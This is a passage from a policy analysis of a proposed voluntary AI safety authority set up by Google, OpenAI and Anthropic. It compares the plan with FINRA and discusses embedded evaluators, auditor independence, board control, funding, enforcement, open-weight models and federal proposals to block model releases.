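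In November 2024 a federal appeals court partly agreed. It ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion would probably destroy the company before any appeal succeeded. The court let the rest of FINRA's case continue, although one judge would have restricted FINRA further. In 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal. The appeals court's ruling was preliminary and did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure is constitutional.

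A voluntary AI authority would largely avoid Alpine's objection, because it would not be using government power when it expelled a member. But under the second stage of Hassabis's plan, a developer that failed the test could not sell its model in the United States. The courts might well insist that a federal agency be able to review the failure before the ban took effect. So the authority could begin without a government overseer, but it would probably need one before its decisions became binding. The review would also have to be quick, because a model may be obsolete after waiting six months for an appeal.

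### Embedded evaluators

In September Anthropic promised to accept embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. With ongoing access, the evaluators should see more than a finished product in the last month before release. By early December neither company appeared to have published common terms for them or announced any of their findings.

The Council on Foreign Relations notes that companies currently grant outside testers access at their own discretion, under a confidentiality agreement, and separately for each release. Continuing access would solve only the last of these problems if the company could still choose its evaluators, end their contracts or forbid them to publish.

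Long contact with one company can also make an evaluator sympathetic to it. Banking regulators have long embedded examiners in banks, and in 2012 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed one of them, Carmen Segarra, about seven months after hiring her. She had concluded that Goldman Sachs, the bank she was examining, lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest, and she said her superiors had pressed her to change the finding. The New York Fed denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. Still, her secret recordings of meetings persuaded many people that the regulator was too deferential to the bank. Segarra worked for a public institution, so the problem evidently didn't arise because the bank paid her.

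The planned authority could choose the evaluators, pay them from a common fund and move them to another developer every year or two. The evaluators would need to see the developer's training plans, incident records and models used only internally, and to report apparent breaches without asking the developer first. The authority could then publish its findings with trade secrets removed. Developers might object that an evaluator who moved from OpenAI to Google would take OpenAI's secrets along. A long wait between postings would reduce that risk, but few people have the skills for this work, and most of them could earn more at a developer.

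The White House accord will bring in external auditors first. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that on 3 December the signatories agreed to hire these auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have a board committee meet by the January date to review compliance. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* supports letting each company pick its own auditor because government licensing can be slow and rigid.

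If the authority opens in 2027, its first applicants for certification are likely to be auditors its founders have already hired. Refusing one would mean telling a founder that its first audit was unreliable. The authority could make a refusal less awkward by publishing its certification criteria before it receives any applications and giving every auditor the same period to meet them.

### Who would control the board and the money?

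A majority of independent directors would help only if the companies did not choose all of them. Even Turing Award winners may have ties to the industry. Geoffrey Hinton worked for Google until 2023 and Yann LeCun for Meta until 2025, while John Hennessy became chairman of Google's parent company, Alphabet, in 2018. The founders could let universities, insurers and civil society groups nominate most of the independent directors.

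The founders would also need to say which votes require more than a simple majority. An independent majority can pass ordinary decisions but may still be unable to strengthen the rules, as on the imaginary board of twelve.

Funding is a more serious weakness for the authority than for FINRA, which has thousands of payers that cannot easily leave. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each paid a third of the authority's budget, a reserve worth one year's spending would cover the gap for three years if one of them left, or for 18 months if two did. The authority could therefore survive a dispute with one founder if it had such a reserve from the start.

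The Council on Foreign Relations suggests using only neutral, non-industry money to pay the people who define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering association. This division is sensible because a few dozen people can write definitions, while large-scale testing needs expensive computing power. But it would protect a standard's wording better than the test results, since a company could still delay or withdraw funding for the equipment needed to test its own model.

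### What could it detect and punish?

Thirty days may be long enough to find some dangerous abilities before a model's release, but Hassabis's wording is "up to" 30 days, so a developer could comply by sharing a model a week before launch. The authority would need to set a minimum period, and a longer one for models that gain unfamiliar abilities. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, and that a certificate may mean little after the developer changes the system.

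A pre-release test also begins too late to catch the most dangerous uses of an unreleased model. Axios reported in late November that many OpenAI and Anthropic employees believed their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released. Amodei confirmed parts of the report and said Anthropic had pushed back its release schedule. If a developer never releases such a model, the planned test might never happen, even though the company could be using the model every day to write software or develop its successor. The best reason to combine embedded evaluators with the authority is that they could see this internal use.

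Nobody has announced what the authority could do to a developer that broke the rules. Hassabis hopes that companies will value the prestige of being a "Frontier Lab". But a developer would earn that title by building a powerful model, so it would keep the title even if it skipped the test. A certificate for passing would be a better reward, if the authority could withdraw it. TechCentral quotes Tom Wheeler, a former head of the Federal Communications Commission, who says that under voluntary compliance "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". He argues that international banking and money-laundering standards worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

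The authority could draw on the government's power in one limited way. The Cato Institute points out that the Federal Trade Commission may be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise, because the promise could deceive customers. A developer that advertised the authority's certificate while ignoring its rules might face such a case. This would not apply to developers that never joined or that left openly.

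### Developers outside the founding three

Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House accord but are not among the authority's reported founders. The leaders of all three reportedly helped stall the industry-funded regulator, so the authority may struggle to recruit these companies. It could admit any developer on equal terms, but a company that joined after the founders had written the standards and chosen the board would have reason to doubt that they were equal.

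Chinese developers have even less reason to join. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only incentive Hassabis's plan offers is access to the American market once passing the test becomes compulsory. The authority as now planned does not offer even that. China has called for a global AI organisation open to every country, and its officials are unlikely to tell developers to submit unreleased models to a body that three American competitors created.

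Open-weight models are harder to control because anyone can keep a copy. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technical barriers do. The authority could test an open-weight model after publication and warn the public about it, but it could not recall the copies. A law could bar American cloud companies from hosting a model that failed, but this would hinder businesses more than determined criminals. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear capabilities might be available in open-source models beyond any government's control. If he is right, tests at the closed developers will miss much of the danger, though they could warn others of abilities that open models are likely to have soon.

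Governments outside the United States would also have little say. TechCentral points out that the plan gives African governments no voice, although their countries would use the models the authority approved. The Council on Foreign Relations expects even American allies to hesitate before accepting an industry-funded US body as the judge of international standards. The companies could offer other countries seats on a committee, but GIFCT's example suggests that this would satisfy few people if the committee could not overrule the board.

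### If the chief executives leave

The authority depends on agreement between a handful of leaders who may not stay in their jobs. Hassabis was Google DeepMind's chief executive when he made his proposal in July, but the late November Axios column describes him as its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. He still supports international rules, but he may now have less day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. Altman or Amodei could leave too, and a successor might see the authority as the previous chief executive's personal project.

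FINRA does not have this problem, because brokerages are legally required to belong to it, whoever runs them. The planned authority could come closer to that stability if contracts bound the companies themselves and kept their payments going through a long notice period, and if it owned its name and the text of its standards. If the companies only announce a partnership, any of them could let it lapse by sending junior staff to meetings and cutting its contribution, as often happens to voluntary projects that have lost their sponsor.

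### The case for starting without the government

Supporters of the authority can fairly argue that waiting for a perfect regulator means having none. By December the White House draft had stalled and Congress had not passed a testing law. The three companies employ many of the people who understand frontier models best. According to Prothom Alo, people involved in the plan doubt that the US government's testing centre has the technical capacity and money to examine the most advanced models. A private body could pay competitive salaries and revise its tests every few months.

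FINRA's history gives this argument some support. After the Supreme Court struck down the law behind an earlier code for investment bankers in 1935, the industry kept a voluntary association going, but it had little power over firms that didn't join. Congress passed the Maloney Act in 1938, and the association became FINRA's predecessor the following year. A voluntary AI authority might likewise develop tests and procedures that Congress could later make compulsory. But the brokers' association became an effective regulator only once it had a statute and SEC oversight, and Congress did not make membership compulsory for another 45 years.

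The expertise argument is weaker for the most dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework*, published in June, says the federal government has resources no private company can replicate, including classified intelligence and expertise on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Without government help, an authority would therefore lack some of the knowledge it needed to judge those risks. If it cooperated closely with the security agencies, foreign developers would trust it less. The authority would also hold every leading developer's secrets, making it an obvious target for spies.

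ARI, which lobbies for AI regulation, accepts in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* that developers should advise on standards. But it argues that government must set the standards and make them compulsory, mainly because companies that would gain from weak rules should not write them. The authority's supporters can best reply that its standards would be public, so outsiders could compare them with the evidence and Congress could replace them. This reply holds only if the authority publishes its tests and results in enough detail, and the companies have not said that it will.

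### Amodei's proposals of 30 November

In his second essay, Amodei proposed that Congress require risk assessments, as well as the audits, embedded evaluators and pause between models mentioned earlier. He also suggested letting the government block a model's training or release. Grande (2026) reported that Amodei and OpenAI's leaders, who issued a separate statement the same day, both pointed to their companies' recent decisions to hold back models that fell short of safety standards. OpenAI's memo called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and for developers to prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

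Amodei's plan would fill two important gaps in the proposed authority. The government could stop a model before or during training, when no pre-release test would apply, and it could do so whether or not the developer had joined the authority. The pause of 60 to 90 days would also cover internal use. If a developer produced a new model every six months, the pause would keep each model out of its successor's development for between a third and a half of that time. Staff could continue with older models, so work on the successor need not stop.

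The two plans could work together. Congress could require tests and let a certified private body carry them out, as it lets FINRA examine brokers under SEC oversight. The authority would then have the membership, fees and sanctions it now lacks, and companies could no longer leave at will. A federal agency could also overrule it. The arrangement still would not bind a Chinese developer that sold nothing in the United States.

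A power to block models also threatens neutrality. After the export controls of June, the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, warned that officials could use such orders against any company that became "inconvenient". Anthropic was in a dispute with the White House around then, so the fear was reasonable whether or not politics had influenced the order. Congress could limit this risk by allowing the government to block a model only after independent testers had found a specific failure, and by requiring it to publish its reasons and defend the decision in court within days. In an emergency, however, officials might want to act before the testers had finished. Congress could let them issue a temporary order that expired after two weeks unless the testers confirmed the danger, though this would sometimes delay a safe model.
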